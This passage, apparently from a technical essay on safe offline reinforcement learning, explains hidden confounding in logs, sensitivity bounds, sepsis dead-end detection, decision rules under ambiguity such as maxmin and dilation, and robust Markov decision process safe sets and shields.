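Logs can't reveal this gap if they omit the condition that drivers responded to. Suppose B is a sharp turn that never causes a violation on a dry road but does so 30% of the time on a wet one, and that the road is wet 40% of the time. A system that always took B would violate the limit 12% of the time. But if drivers took B only on dry roads, and the table has no column for the weather, B's record shows no violations. B passes after 59 rows, and after 6,000 rows its bound is 0.05%, so the extra data only make the learner more confident in a false-safe verdict.

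This is hidden confounding, the problem that puddles caused for the warehouse trolley. It can also make an action seem more dangerous than it is, as when doctors give a strong drug mainly to patients who look worse than their charts suggest.

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, argue that unobserved confounding occurs in almost any records where the behaviour policy is unknown. Doctors, for instance, act on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, but little of that is recorded. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, call ordinary methods of learning a model from such logs "fundamentally inconsistent", meaning the methods converge on the wrong model. They propose using recorded variables related to the hidden one. Air humidity, if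 logged, could be such a variable for wet roads.

### From hidden influence to an ambiguity set

Without such a variable, a learner can still calculate how strong the hidden influence would have to be to change the verdict. This is called sensitivity analysis. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe the strength of the influence with a number Γ (gamma) of at least 1. It limits how far the odds of choosing an action can differ between someone who sees the hidden factor and the average in the logs:

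1/Γ ≤ (odds of the action given the hidden factor) ÷ (average odds of the action) ≤ Γ

At Γ = 1, the hidden factor has no influence on the choice. Suppose drivers take an action in 20% of cases, or odds of 1 to 4. With Γ = 2, the odds under any hidden condition can lie between 1 to 8 and 1 to 2, so drivers take the action in 11% to 33% of cases under that condition.

Now suppose the action led to a violation in 3% of its rows, and the logs are so long that sampling error is negligible. For the 20% of cases in which drivers took it, the rate is 3%. For the other 80% nobody knows what it would have done. But with Γ = 2, cases in which the action leads to a violation can be at most twice as common there, and no less than half as common. The rate in those cases is therefore between 1.5% and 6%. Over all cases, the violation rate if the system always takes the action is between

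0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 1.8% and 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.4%

The ambiguity set contains every world that fits both the logs and the limit on Γ, the strength of hidden influence. The action passes if the learner assumes no hidden influence, but it fails once the limit on Γ rises above about 1.83, so it fails at Γ = 2. Longer logs would not narrow the range of worlds in the set.

The logs contain no information about Γ, so someone has to choose it. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) likewise leaves the choice to policymakers, based on their prior beliefs about how strong the confounding is.

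The method does not help with the sharp turn, though, because drivers never took it on wet roads and no finite Γ describes that behaviour. A finite Γ would mean that at least a few drivers did take the turn on wet roads, in which case an endless clean record would show that it is safe. With shorter logs, a finite Γ does add some caution. For a rarely used action, Γ = 2 raises the number of clean rows required from 59 to 119.

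Small hidden influences compound over a sequence of decisions. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, a hidden coin flip alone determines whether a run ends well, and the actions have no effect. At each step, the operator picks action 1 slightly more often if the coin is favourable (59% of the time) than if it is unfavourable (41%). This corresponds to Γ = 2, where their Γ compares the odds of picking action 1 under the two coin results. After 10 steps, runs in which the operator always picked action 1 are 32 times as likely to come from a favourable coin as from an unfavourable one. In unlimited logs, 97% of such runs end well, so a policy of always taking action 1 looks 97% safe, although only 50% of its runs would end well.

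The ambiguity set therefore quickly becomes too large to be useful if the hidden factor can influence every decision. Namkoong and colleagues instead assume that it influences only one. Their example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Unrecorded illnesses may affect whether doctors give antibiotics on arrival, while later treatment follows protocol. They generated logs with Γ = 5 in a simulator and compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. Their bounds identified the better policy for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which multiplies or divides each outcome by Γ, stopped identifying it at 1.75. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), bounds that allow confounding at every decision become uninformative at a Γ of around 1.5.

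The result is encouraging, but the simulator was built to satisfy the assumption that only one decision is confounded. Kallus and Zhou allow hidden factors at every step, provided past actions don't influence them. That would include a patient's income but not an unrecorded infection that gets worse under the wrong treatment.

### Dead ends in intensive care

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, tried to infer from real hospital records which patients had reached a dead-end, which they define as a state from which death is certain whatever the doctors do. This is a much narrower category than an infeasible state, since at a tolerance of 5%, a state is infeasible if even the best treatment leaves a 6% risk of death.

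The study used data on 19,611 patients with sepsis, 1,881 of whom died, from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. For each four-hour block, the records contained 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments. Each treatment combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The study used 75% of the patients for training and 20% for testing, which came to 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died.

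One neural network condensed each patient's history into a state. For each treatment, a second estimated the lowest probability of death that later treatment could achieve, and a third estimated the highest probability of recovery. Every stay ends in death or recovery, so the third is nearly redundant in theory, but it served as a check on errors in the second. Like FOCAL's paired networks, both learned from the same records, so comparing them cannot reveal a bias in those records.

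Taking the minimum over treatments again tends to make states look too hopeful, and Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that such errors would cause the method to miss dead-ends. They therefore judged each state by its median treatment instead of its best one. This avoids relying on the most extreme estimate but departs from the definition of a dead-end, since a patient's median treatment could be bad even when several others would work.

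A true dead-end has a 100% probability of death, but the method raised a red flag at an estimated 25% because that threshold gave the fewest false positives and false negatives. Training also oversampled the final hours of patients who died, so the 25% is probably better understood as a score than as a death rate.

| Finding | Patients who died | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment flagged red 24 hours before the end of the record | over 12% | 0.6% |
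| State flagged red 48 hours before the end | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Red flag lasting more than eight hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The flags clearly carry information, but survivors outnumbered the patients who died by more than nine to one, so even a small error rate among survivors can make a noticeable share of the flags wrong. If the last row applies to the whole test set, about 92 patients who died and 13 who survived had long-lasting red flags, so the verdict that nothing could save the patient was wrong for about one in eight of them.

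Fatemi and colleagues also compared 77 survivors with 74 patients who died, aligned by the time of their first red or yellow flag (yellow used a looser threshold). Before the flag, the two groups had similar estimated values and similar scores on a standard measure of organ failure. Both groups' estimated values worsened four to eight hours before the flag, and after it the values for the patients who died fell sharply. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that the two groups did not differ inherently and that better treatments were available. However, the groups were similar only in what the hospital recorded, and an undiagnosed heart condition could have separated them from the beginning.

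For patients who died, the study counts the last record as death, though sometimes that was when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. If doctors stop treating patients they consider beyond saving, those patients die and the records seem to confirm the doctors' judgment, whether or not it was right. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) calls a related problem the "palliative confounder". A learner can imitate care that was never meant to cure and score higher on the usual evaluations for doing so.

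No one can treat the same patient again in a different way, so the study had no confirmed dead-ends to compare its flags with. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method at another hospital, and they warn against taking a red flag as proof of a dead-end.

A follow-up, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), replaces each single estimate with a distribution of possible outcomes, so a flag can depend on the worst ones. This represents randomness in outcomes better, but it does not represent uncertainty from limited data or hidden factors.

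### Treatment policies learned from hospital records

Unrecorded factors can also undermine studies that recommend treatments. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2025 study that used data from more than 14,000 patients with septic shock to learn a policy for when to start the drug vasopressin. The study projected that following this policy would reduce the odds of death by 19%. But an unrecorded factor could explain the whole effect if it were associated with both the treatment and death by a ratio of 1.46 each. The data lacked some obvious candidates, such as which antibiotics patients received and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection.

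In randomised trials, vasopressin and similar drugs reduced the risk of death by about 5%, but the margin of error includes no effect. Those trials mostly tested whether to give the drugs rather than when, so they don't refute the projection. Murray and colleagues consider the small effect a reason for caution and note some evidence that timing matters.

Pessimism does not fix hidden confounding. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* uses a pessimistic method and states that the method cannot correct for how doctors selected patients for treatment.

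Logs often contain few relevant records as well. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* evaluated a sedation policy on 2,531 patients, but the policy differed so much from what the doctors had done that the evaluation carried only as much information as three patients would. In a second group of 274 patients, it carried as much as eight would. With no failures among three patients, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) proposes reporting an interval instead of a single number for treatments that the records do not support.

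## Should a set of plausible models be judged by its worst member?

An upper confidence bound and a limit on hidden influence both give the learner a range of violation rates. So far, an action has passed only if the highest rate in its range was within the tolerance. This guards against false-safe verdicts, but it makes the verdict depend entirely on the model with the highest rate, however unlikely that model is. Decision theorists have argued about such rules for decades, mostly using examples about drawing balls from urns.

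### Ellsberg's urns

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes two urns with 100 balls each. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls. The other contains only red and black balls, but the player doesn't know how many of each. The player picks an urn and a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn whose mix they know.

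No single probability explains this. Someone who prefers to bet on red from the known urn must think red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown one. The same goes for black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

Daniel Ellsberg devised the experiment to challenge the statistician Leonard Savage's theory that a rational person acts as if they had a single probability for each event and maximised expected utility. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he argued that people who depart from Savage's theory do so deliberately. They act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than they believe, though they don't expect it to happen.

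### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose paper appeared in a journal in 1989, explain such choices with a set of probability distributions, or priors. They value a bet *f* by

J(f) = min over P in K of E_P[u(f)]

where K is the set of priors, u is the utility of an outcome and E_P is the average under the prior P. The player works out the expected utility of each bet under every prior in K, keeps the lowest figure, and picks the bet for which that figure is highest. Suppose utility equals dollars and K allows any share of red balls from 40% to 60% in the unknown urn. A bet on either colour from that urn is then worth $40, while a bet on the known urn is worth $50.

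If a safe outcome counts as 1 and a violation as 0, the lowest expected utility is one minus the highest violation rate. The maxmin rule therefore selects the action with the lowest upper bound on its violation rate.

Standard expected utility assumes an axiom called independence. If someone prefers *f* to *g*, they should still prefer the mixture with *f* after mixing both with any third bet *h*, for instance by tossing a coin and playing *h* on tails. Ellsberg's players violate this. They are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn, so they should stay indifferent after mixing each bet with the bet on black. Mixing red with black amounts to tossing a coin to choose the colour, and mixing black with black is just the bet on black. But the players prefer the coin toss, because it gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, which is as good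 as betting on the known urn.

Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with two axioms:

- Certainty independence requires the preference to survive mixing only when *h* is worth the same whichever ball comes up.
- Uncertainty aversion requires that if someone is indifferent between two bets, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The remaining axioms are standard, including the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive. Under the theorem, preferences satisfy all these axioms if and only if the formula above represents them for some utility function and some closed, convex set K. K is unique unless the person is indifferent between all bets.

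The theorem assumes uncertainty aversion, so it does not prove that a rational person must be pessimistic. Its axioms also do not mention data. K describes how someone chooses, so two engineers who have read the same logs can have different sets. Gilboa and Schmeidler also allow K to be read as the set of distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, but the theorem neither requires nor rules out a learner's choice to use a 95% confidence interval as K.

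### What the prior decides for action B

A Bayesian learner doesn't need a set of plausible models. It starts with one prior over B's violation rate, updates it with the 10 clean rows and judges B by the average of the updated distribution. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the average after *k* violations in *n* rows is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For B that is 1/12, or 8.3%, so B fails at a tolerance of 5%.

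Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. Statisticians like it because the result doesn't depend on whether they describe the unknown as a rate or, say, as odds. With this prior, the average is (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). For B that is 0.5/11, or 4.5%, so B passes.

Both priors are reasonable defaults for someone who knows nothing about B, and 10 rows are too few to show which to use. B would pass under both priors with 18 or more clean rows and fail under both with eight or fewer, so the choice of prior can change the result only between those counts.

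These priors act like extra rows. The uniform prior counts as two rows, one of them a violation, and the Jeffreys prior counts as one row with half a violation. One way to build a set K is to include every prior of this type that counts as at most two rows, with any share of violations among them.

| Action | Average, uniform prior | Average, Jeffreys prior | Range of averages over K |
|---|---|---|---|
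| A | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.0% to 2.5% |
| B | 8.3% | 4.5% | 0% to 16.7% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0% to 100% |

A passes under every prior in K, so its verdict comes from the data. B passes under some priors and fails under others. This is the best argument for using a set, because with a single prior we would have had a verdict on B without seeing that it depended on the choice of prior. However, the two-row limit is also arbitrary. Under the worst prior in this K, a clean action needs 38 rows to pass, compared with 59 under the upper confidence bound.

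Plain averaging already removes much of the false optimism in the raw frequencies, which made B look safer than A. Under either prior alone, A looks safer. But a prior that puts nearly all its weight on each action either always failing or never failing can make B look safer again.

### Less pessimistic rules

Alpha-maxmin takes a weighted average of the worst and best values:

α · min over P in K of E_P[u(f)] + (1 − α) · max over P in K of E_P[u(f)]

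At α = 1 the rule is maxmin. At α = 0.25, B's violation rate counts as 4.2%, and B passes for any α up to 0.3. The rule uses only the two ends of the range, so it gives the same result whether most of the plausible models lie near the top or the bottom.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) proposed the smooth ambiguity model, which uses every model:

∫ φ(E_P[u(f)]) dμ(P)

Here μ gives the probability of each model. The function φ is concave, so a bad model lowers the value more than a correspondingly good model raises it. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to Bayesian averaging.

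Variational preferences, introduced by Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), replace the hard edge of K with a penalty:

min over all P of { E_P[u(f)] + c(P) }

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, explain such formulas as a game in which nature picks the distribution that hurts the player most, but must pay the player an amount that depends on the distribution it picks. Maxmin is the case where this payment is zero for distributions inside K and infinite for those outside it.

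The smooth and variational approaches can coincide. Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, judge a policy by the left-hand side of

(1/γ) ln ∫ e^(γ·cost(θ)) dμ₀(θ) = max over μ of { ∫ cost(θ) dμ(θ) − (1/γ) · KL(μ‖μ₀) }

where θ is the unknown model, μ₀ is the initial belief about it, and KL measures how far another belief μ departs from μ₀. The left-hand side is of the smooth type. The right-hand side is of the variational type, with costs instead of utilities. As γ approaches zero the result becomes the Bayesian average, and as γ grows without limit it becomes the worst case.

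Suppose each violation counts as a loss of 1 and γ is 10. If one model's violation rate is 10 percentage points higher than another's, its weight is scaled up by about 2.7 times as much. With the Jeffreys prior, B's rate rises from 4.5% to 7.8%, so B fails. A's rate stays at 2.1% because, with 400 rows of data, the plausible models differ little. The rule is attractive because it adds caution mainly where data are scarce.

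Minimax regret compares each action with what would have been best in hindsight. With U(a, P) as the expected utility of action *a* under model P, it chooses the action that minimises

max over P in K of [ max over b of U(b, P) − U(a, P) ]

Suppose completing a task is worth 1, a violation is worth −19 and stopping is worth 0. If p is the violation rate for B, taking B is worth (1 − p) − 19p, or 1 − 20p, which breaks even at a rate of 5%. If the learner takes B and the rate is 16.7%, its regret is 2.3. If it stops and the rate is zero, its regret is 1. Its largest possible regret is smaller if it stops, so it stops. If the range for B ended at 9%, the two regrets would be 0.8 and 1, and the learner would take B even though the worst rate was above 5%.

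With these settings every rule accepts A and rejects C. They disagree only about B.

### Worst cases and likelihood

Critics usually object that maxmin ignores how likely each model is. It treats B, whose failure rate could be anything from 0 to 16.7%, like an action that failed in 16.7% of a million rows. A player whose K includes every possible composition of the unknown urn would take a certain $1 over a bet on it.

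Leaving far-fetched models out of K helps, but a slight difference in plausibility can then decide whether a model has full influence or none. The smooth and variational rules avoid this cutoff, but they need μ or c(P), which sparse data can't determine any better than they can determine a single prior.

Worst-case protection also has a drawback. In *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021), Blesch and Eisenhauer consider a player who guesses the share of black balls in an urn after 50 draws and loses the square of the error. One rule is to guess the share observed in the draws. A more cautious rule is to move that guess a tenth of the way towards one half.

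The cautious rule has a worst-case expected loss of 0.0041, compared with 0.0050 for the other rule. Averaged evenly over all possible shares, its loss is slightly higher, at 0.0035 compared with 0.0033. The cautious rule is therefore better under maximin and minimax regret, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior would choose the other. The difference in average loss is small here, but for B, caution could rule out the only action that would have completed the task.

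### When more information widens the range

A more serious problem arises when the learner receives new information. Suppose an action fails in exactly 4% of uses and a warning lamp is lit in half of all uses, but nobody knows how the lamp is related to the failures. Before looking at the lamp, the learner accepts the action because 4% is within its 5% tolerance.

If the lamp is lit, the failure rate could be anywhere from zero, if all failures happen when the lamp is off, to 8%, if they all happen when it is lit. The range is the same if the lamp is off. A learner that updates each model separately and judges by the worst one will therefore reject the action whether the lamp is lit or off.

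Statisticians call this widening dilation. With a single prior it cannot happen, because the updated probabilities must average out to the original one.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show how a similar effect leads people to abandon their plans. An urn contains 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. A player wins $10 if the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't, the player learns this and then bets on red or black for the same $10.

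Before the draw, planning to bet on red is better. That plan is worth $6.67, because red and yellow together make up exactly 80 of the 120 balls. Planning to bet on black is worth only $3.33 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls. But once the player hears that the ball isn't yellow, the chance of black is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of red is between 0 and 2/3, so a maxmin player switches to black. A player who foresees this switch would pay up to $3.33 not to hear the announcement.

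The player could stick to the original plan, but this also has odd effects. Suppose the player can win the prize for yellow only by paying a fee in advance. If the fee is $3, the player pays it and later bets on red, but if it is $4, the player declines and later bets on black. Once the ball is known not to be yellow, the two situations differ only in money already spent. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider both reactions embarrassing for a theory of rational choice.

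More accurate information can worsen the conflict between worst-case judgements made before and after it arrives. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives an example in which a new policy has an average effect of either −t or +t with equal probability, where t is somewhere between 1 and 3. Every prior therefore puts the expected effect at zero. A study then reports the correct sign 90% of the time. The expected effect is between −2.4 and −0.8 after an unfavourable report, and between 0.8 and 2.4 after a favourable one. The two reports are equally likely, so the worst cases average −0.8, compared with zero before the study. With a perfectly accurate study the average would be −1, and with an uninformative one it would be zero.

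Lim concludes that decision-makers should judge by the worst case after seeing the data only if, roughly, no restriction on their set of models links groups of models that the data can distinguish. The requirement that the effects cancel out is such a restriction.

Epstein and Schneider (2003) had already found a condition that prevents reversals, called rectangularity. A set of models is rectangular if it contains every model made by combining one member's probabilities for what the learner will observe with other members' probabilities for what happens after each observation.

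The set in the lamp example isn't rectangular. It contains a model with an 8% failure rate when the lamp is lit and another with 8% when it is off, but none with 8% in both cases, because the overall rate would then be 8% instead of 4%. Adding the missing models makes the set rectangular. The action is then rejected both before and after anyone looks at the lamp, but this consistency arises only because the learner no longer uses its knowledge that the overall rate is 4%. A similar rectangularity assumption is usual in robust Markov decision processes because it keeps planning manageable.

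Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to this solution because they think a theory of rational choice shouldn't apply only to certain kinds of information. Their urn's set is rectangular if players are told whether the ball is black, but not if they are told whether it is yellow. They also think Ellsberg's players mistakenly treat an urn that nobody has rigged with a suspicion that is justified in ordinary life, where the person who offers a bet often knows more about the odds.

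The final version, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), appeared with several replies in a special issue of *Economics and Philosophy*. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler answered that consistency is only one part of rationality, and that if the evidence doesn't support any particular prior, adopting one just to satisfy Savage's axioms may be less reasonable than violating them. Another reply was that urns are too narrow a test and that people facing real problems may have good reasons to be wary of ambiguity.

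Both sides have a point about learning from logs. The two priors for B show that the evidence doesn't always support a single number. The suspicion that the odds are rigged also has a counterpart here, the optimizer's curse. But reversals remain a practical problem even when the logs are fixed, because the system observes a new state at every step and may abandon a plan it had judged safe.

### A threshold is not a utility

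The theories above rank options, whereas a feasibility judgment compares each option with a fixed limit. Being equally more pessimistic about every option leaves the ranking unchanged, but it can change which options are judged acceptable. If a learner added 3 percentage points to all the averages under the uniform prior, A would still rank above B, but its rate would be 5.2%, so the learner would reject it and call the state infeasible.

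A threshold also ignores benefits. With a 5% limit, an action that achieves almost nothing passes at a 4.9% violation rate, while a very valuable one fails at 5.1%. The earlier example with a loss of 19 produced the same 5% cut-off from utilities, but only because stopping was worth 0. For a vehicle on a railway crossing, stopping may be the most dangerous choice, and maximising utility would account for that.

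Worst-case judgment is easier to defend when an action has to meet a threshold. The action passes only if its predicted violation rate is within the tolerance under every model in the set.

The vote has to be on one policy. Suppose a robot must go through one of two doors and one of them, nobody knows which, leads to a ledge. Under each model there is a safe door, so every model classifies the state as feasible. Yet neither door is safe under both models, and choosing at random gives a 50% chance of falling under either. For a feasible verdict that holds across the set, the learner needs

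some policy π such that, for every P in K, the chance of a violation is at most the tolerance.

Checking each model separately for a safe policy would produce a false-safe verdict here, even with the true model in the set.

### Bounding harm over plausible theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use likelihood to decide which models to consider, then apply a threshold to the worst case among them. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, one of which is correct. A majority vote on whether an action is harmful may overrule the member who is right, but the highest probability of harm that any member predicts cannot be lower than the true probability.

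Some theories fit the data better than others, so their method weights each theory by its posterior, which is its probability given the data. When the data are independent samples, the method picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, that theory's predicted probability of harm is at least the true probability. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, so it doesn't show that this bound holds for an action with 10 rows.

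A second bound doesn't need independent samples. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction β of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If β is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at all times. The highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the set is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

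For example, each action might have 101 theories, with violation rates of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, all equally likely at first. For δ = 5%, β would have to be just under 0.05/101, or about 0.0005.

| Action | Highest rate in the set | 95% confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 3.6% |
| B | 41% | 25.9% |
| C | 100% | 100% |

A only just passes, and B and C fail. The new bounds are higher partly because they remain valid even if the learner checks them repeatedly as data arrive, while a confidence bound covers a single check. The new bounds also depend on the true rate being one of the 101 rates in the grid. A finer grid would make that more plausible, but it would also give each theory a lower initial probability and so raise the bounds.

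Including the true theory matters even more when the logs omit something. Drivers took the sharp turn only on dry roads. Under one theory the turn is always safe, and under another it is dangerous on wet roads. Both theories predict the same logs, so more rows never change their relative probability. The bound keeps ruling out the turn if the learner gives the second theory enough initial probability, but it offers no protection if the learner leaves that theory out. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, noting that even unlimited data may be compatible with theories that wrongly predict harm.

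An experiment tested the bounds in a simulated game in which an agent chose among 10 actions at each of up to 25 steps. Each action's average reward depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, one of 1,024 possible lists. Rewards above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so safety conflicted directly with reward. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated probability of causing an explosion was above a threshold.

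Over 10,000 games, the second bound rarely blocked anything when β was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. With β close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. A 95% guarantee with 1,024 equally likely theories would require β below about 0.00005.

At intermediate values, the bound performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The test probably favoured averaging, because the simulator drew the hidden list from the same uniform prior that the agent started with. No one can ensure such a match for B, where switching between two reasonable priors changed the verdict. The agent also collected new evidence as it played, which a learner with fixed logs cannot do.

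## How does a robust Markov decision process compute a safe set?

When a system acts repeatedly, we need to know the worst case over a whole run, not just for each action. A robust Markov decision process can compute this. It has the same states and actions as an ordinary Markov decision process, but each state-action pair has a set of plausible next-state distributions instead of just one.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe the model as a game between an agent and an adversary. The agent picks an action, the adversary picks a distribution from the ambiguity set, and the next state is drawn at random from that distribution. The adversary is a mathematical device for finding the highest risk that the set allows, and it need not represent anyone trying to make the system fail.

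### The robust Bellman recursion

Let R(s) be the lowest violation probability that the agent can guarantee from state *s*, whatever the adversary does. It satisfies a robust version of the backup used in ordinary planning:

R(s) = 1 if s is unsafe

R(s) = min over actions a of max over P in K(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · R(s′) otherwise

Here K(s, a) is the set of plausible distributions after action *a* in state *s*, and the sum runs over the possible next states *s′*. The maximum finds the worst distribution for each action, and the minimum picks the action whose worst case is lowest. The robust safe set contains every state where R(s) is at most the tolerance α.

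Suppose a system has to pass two stations in a row and takes action A, B or C at each. If there is no violation, it moves on, and after the second station the run ends safely. The actions work the same way at both stations, so the upper bounds on the chance of a violation from the earlier logs still apply: 3.6% for A, 25.9% for B and 100% for C. The recursion works backwards from the end.

| State | Worst case if the system takes A | B | C | R(s) |
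|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second station | 3.6% | 25.9% | 100% | 3.6% |
| First station | 7.1% | 28.6% | 100% | 7.1% |

The 7.1% comes from 0.036 × 1 + 0.964 × 0.036, the risk of a violation at the first station plus the risk of passing it safely and having a violation at the second. With a tolerance of 5%, only the second station is feasible. A planner that used the raw frequencies would classify both as feasible and take B twice, at an estimated risk of zero. But if A's true rate is 2%, taking A twice has a risk of only 4.0%, so the robust verdict on the first station is false-unsafe.

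The gap between estimate and bound grows with the length of the run. Over 20 stations, always taking A has a 33% chance of a violation if its rate is 2%, and about 52% if its rate is 3.6%. For B, the raw frequency still gives 0%. Keeping the risk over 20 stations within 5% requires a violation rate of at most 0.26% per use. For an action with no logged violations, it takes 1,169 rows to establish that rate, compared with 59 to establish a 5% limit for a single use.

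If the system can return to earlier states, there is no last station to start from. The usual method sets R to 1 in unsafe states and 0 everywhere else, then applies the recursion repeatedly. After *t* rounds, R is the worst-case probability of a violation within *t* steps. R rises towards its final value with each round, so stopping early can label an unsafe state as safe. On an endless line of stations, R at A is 3.6% after one round but approaches 100% as the rounds continue.

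Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by working with upper bounds. They accept any function β for which one round of the recursion gives a value no higher than β in every state. Any such β is an upper bound on the values the recursion produces when it starts from zero. Those values begin at or below β, and they stay there after every round because raising the values of next states never lowers the result. Setting β to 1 everywhere always qualifies, but it makes every state infeasible.

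Their shield uses these bounds to track a violation budget, which is the risk the agent can still take. Suppose the tolerance at the first station is 10%. Taking A there carries a risk of up to 3.6%, which leaves a budget of about 6.6% if the agent reaches the second station safely. There the agent can take B up to 14% of the time and A otherwise. A shield that tested each action separately would always forbid B. Under mild assumptions, the budget shield permits exactly the policies that are safe in the robust model.

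### Containment and monotonicity

Write risk(π, P) for the probability that policy π ever causes a violation if P is the true model. A state belongs to the robust safe set for an ambiguity set K if some policy π satisfies

risk(π, P) ≤ α for every P in K.

Suppose the true model P* is in K. Then the inequality holds for P*, so π keeps the true risk within α and the state is feasible under P*. The robust safe set therefore lies inside the true safe set.

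Enlarging the ambiguity set K can only shrink the safe set or leave it unchanged. If a larger set K′ contains every model in K, a policy that passes under every model in K′ also passes under every model in K, so every state feasible for K′ is also feasible for K. If the upper bound on A rose from 3.6% to 5.1%, the second station would become infeasible too. If the logged data had no rows for any action, K would include a model in which every action leads straight to a violation, and the safe set would contain no state in which the system still has to act.

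Containment also protects against the optimizer's curse. If the true model is in K, the bound holds for every policy at once, so searching through many policies can't cause a false-safe verdict.

The learner can't be certain that K contains the true model, but a robust policy does at least as well in reality as its computed worst case with at least the probability that K contains that model. Grand-Clément sets the proof as an exercise. In the station example, the bounds on A and B each hold with 95% confidence, and the bound on C always holds because it excludes nothing. All three therefore hold together with at least 90% confidence, and when they do, every verdict of "feasible" is correct.

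Neither proof helps if K omits the true transition probabilities for a reason that more rows can't reveal, as with the sharp turn that drivers took only on dry roads. Adding rows then enlarges the robust safe set until it includes unsafe states.

### Choosing the policy before the model

The earlier example of two doors, one of which leads to a ledge, showed that a state is feasible only if one policy works under every model. In symbols, the correct test and the one that looks for a safe policy in each model separately compare these quantities with α:

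min over π of max over P of risk(π, P)

max over P of min over π of risk(π, P)

In the second expression, the policy can depend on which model is true, so the second value is never higher than the first and can be much lower. For the two doors, the gap depends on the ambiguity set:

| Ambiguity set | Policy chosen first | Model chosen first |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one door is unsafe, and nobody knows which | 50% | 0% |
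| The first door fails with some probability q, the second with probability 1 − q | 50% | 50% |
| Each door may be safe or unsafe, whatever the other is | 100% | 100% |

The first row is the original example. The second row adds mixtures of its two models, which makes the tests agree because the adversary can now set q to 50%. Both doors are then equally dangerous, so knowing the model doesn't help. The tests also agree in the third row, because its set includes a model in which both doors are unsafe. Grand-Clément proves that, for discounted rewards, the order makes no difference in two broad classes of ambiguity sets, which include the sets in the second and third rows.

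A learner with several neural networks can make the same mistake. Suppose one network gives violation values of −1 for steering left and 2 for steering right, and another gives 2 and −1. If the learner first picks the best action for each network separately, it gets −1 from both, and the state looks feasible. It should first take the larger value for each action, which is 2 for both, so the state is infeasible. FOCAL follows this order, using the larger of two estimates for each action.

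A policy can also use past observations. Grand-Clément analyses a case similar to the two doors, where the system returns to the same choice every second step and a wrong pick only forfeits a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that ignores the past can guarantee a total reward of 2.37. A policy that chooses at random once and then uses the result to stick with the good option can guarantee 4.29. At the ledge this information comes too late, because the first wrong pick is the violation. Observation would help if the robot could first test a door harmlessly, such as by rolling a ball through it.

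### Rectangular ambiguity sets

The recursion finds the worst distribution for each state-action pair separately, so the ambiguity set must allow this. A set is (s,a)-rectangular if any plausible distribution for one state-action pair can occur together with any plausible distribution for another. It is s-rectangular if this holds only between different states, while the distributions for different actions in the same state may be linked. The third row of the table is (s,a)-rectangular. The first two are only s-rectangular, because if one door is safe, the other is not.

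Without any such assumption, even finding the worst model for a fixed policy is NP-hard, as Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) note in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*. This means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

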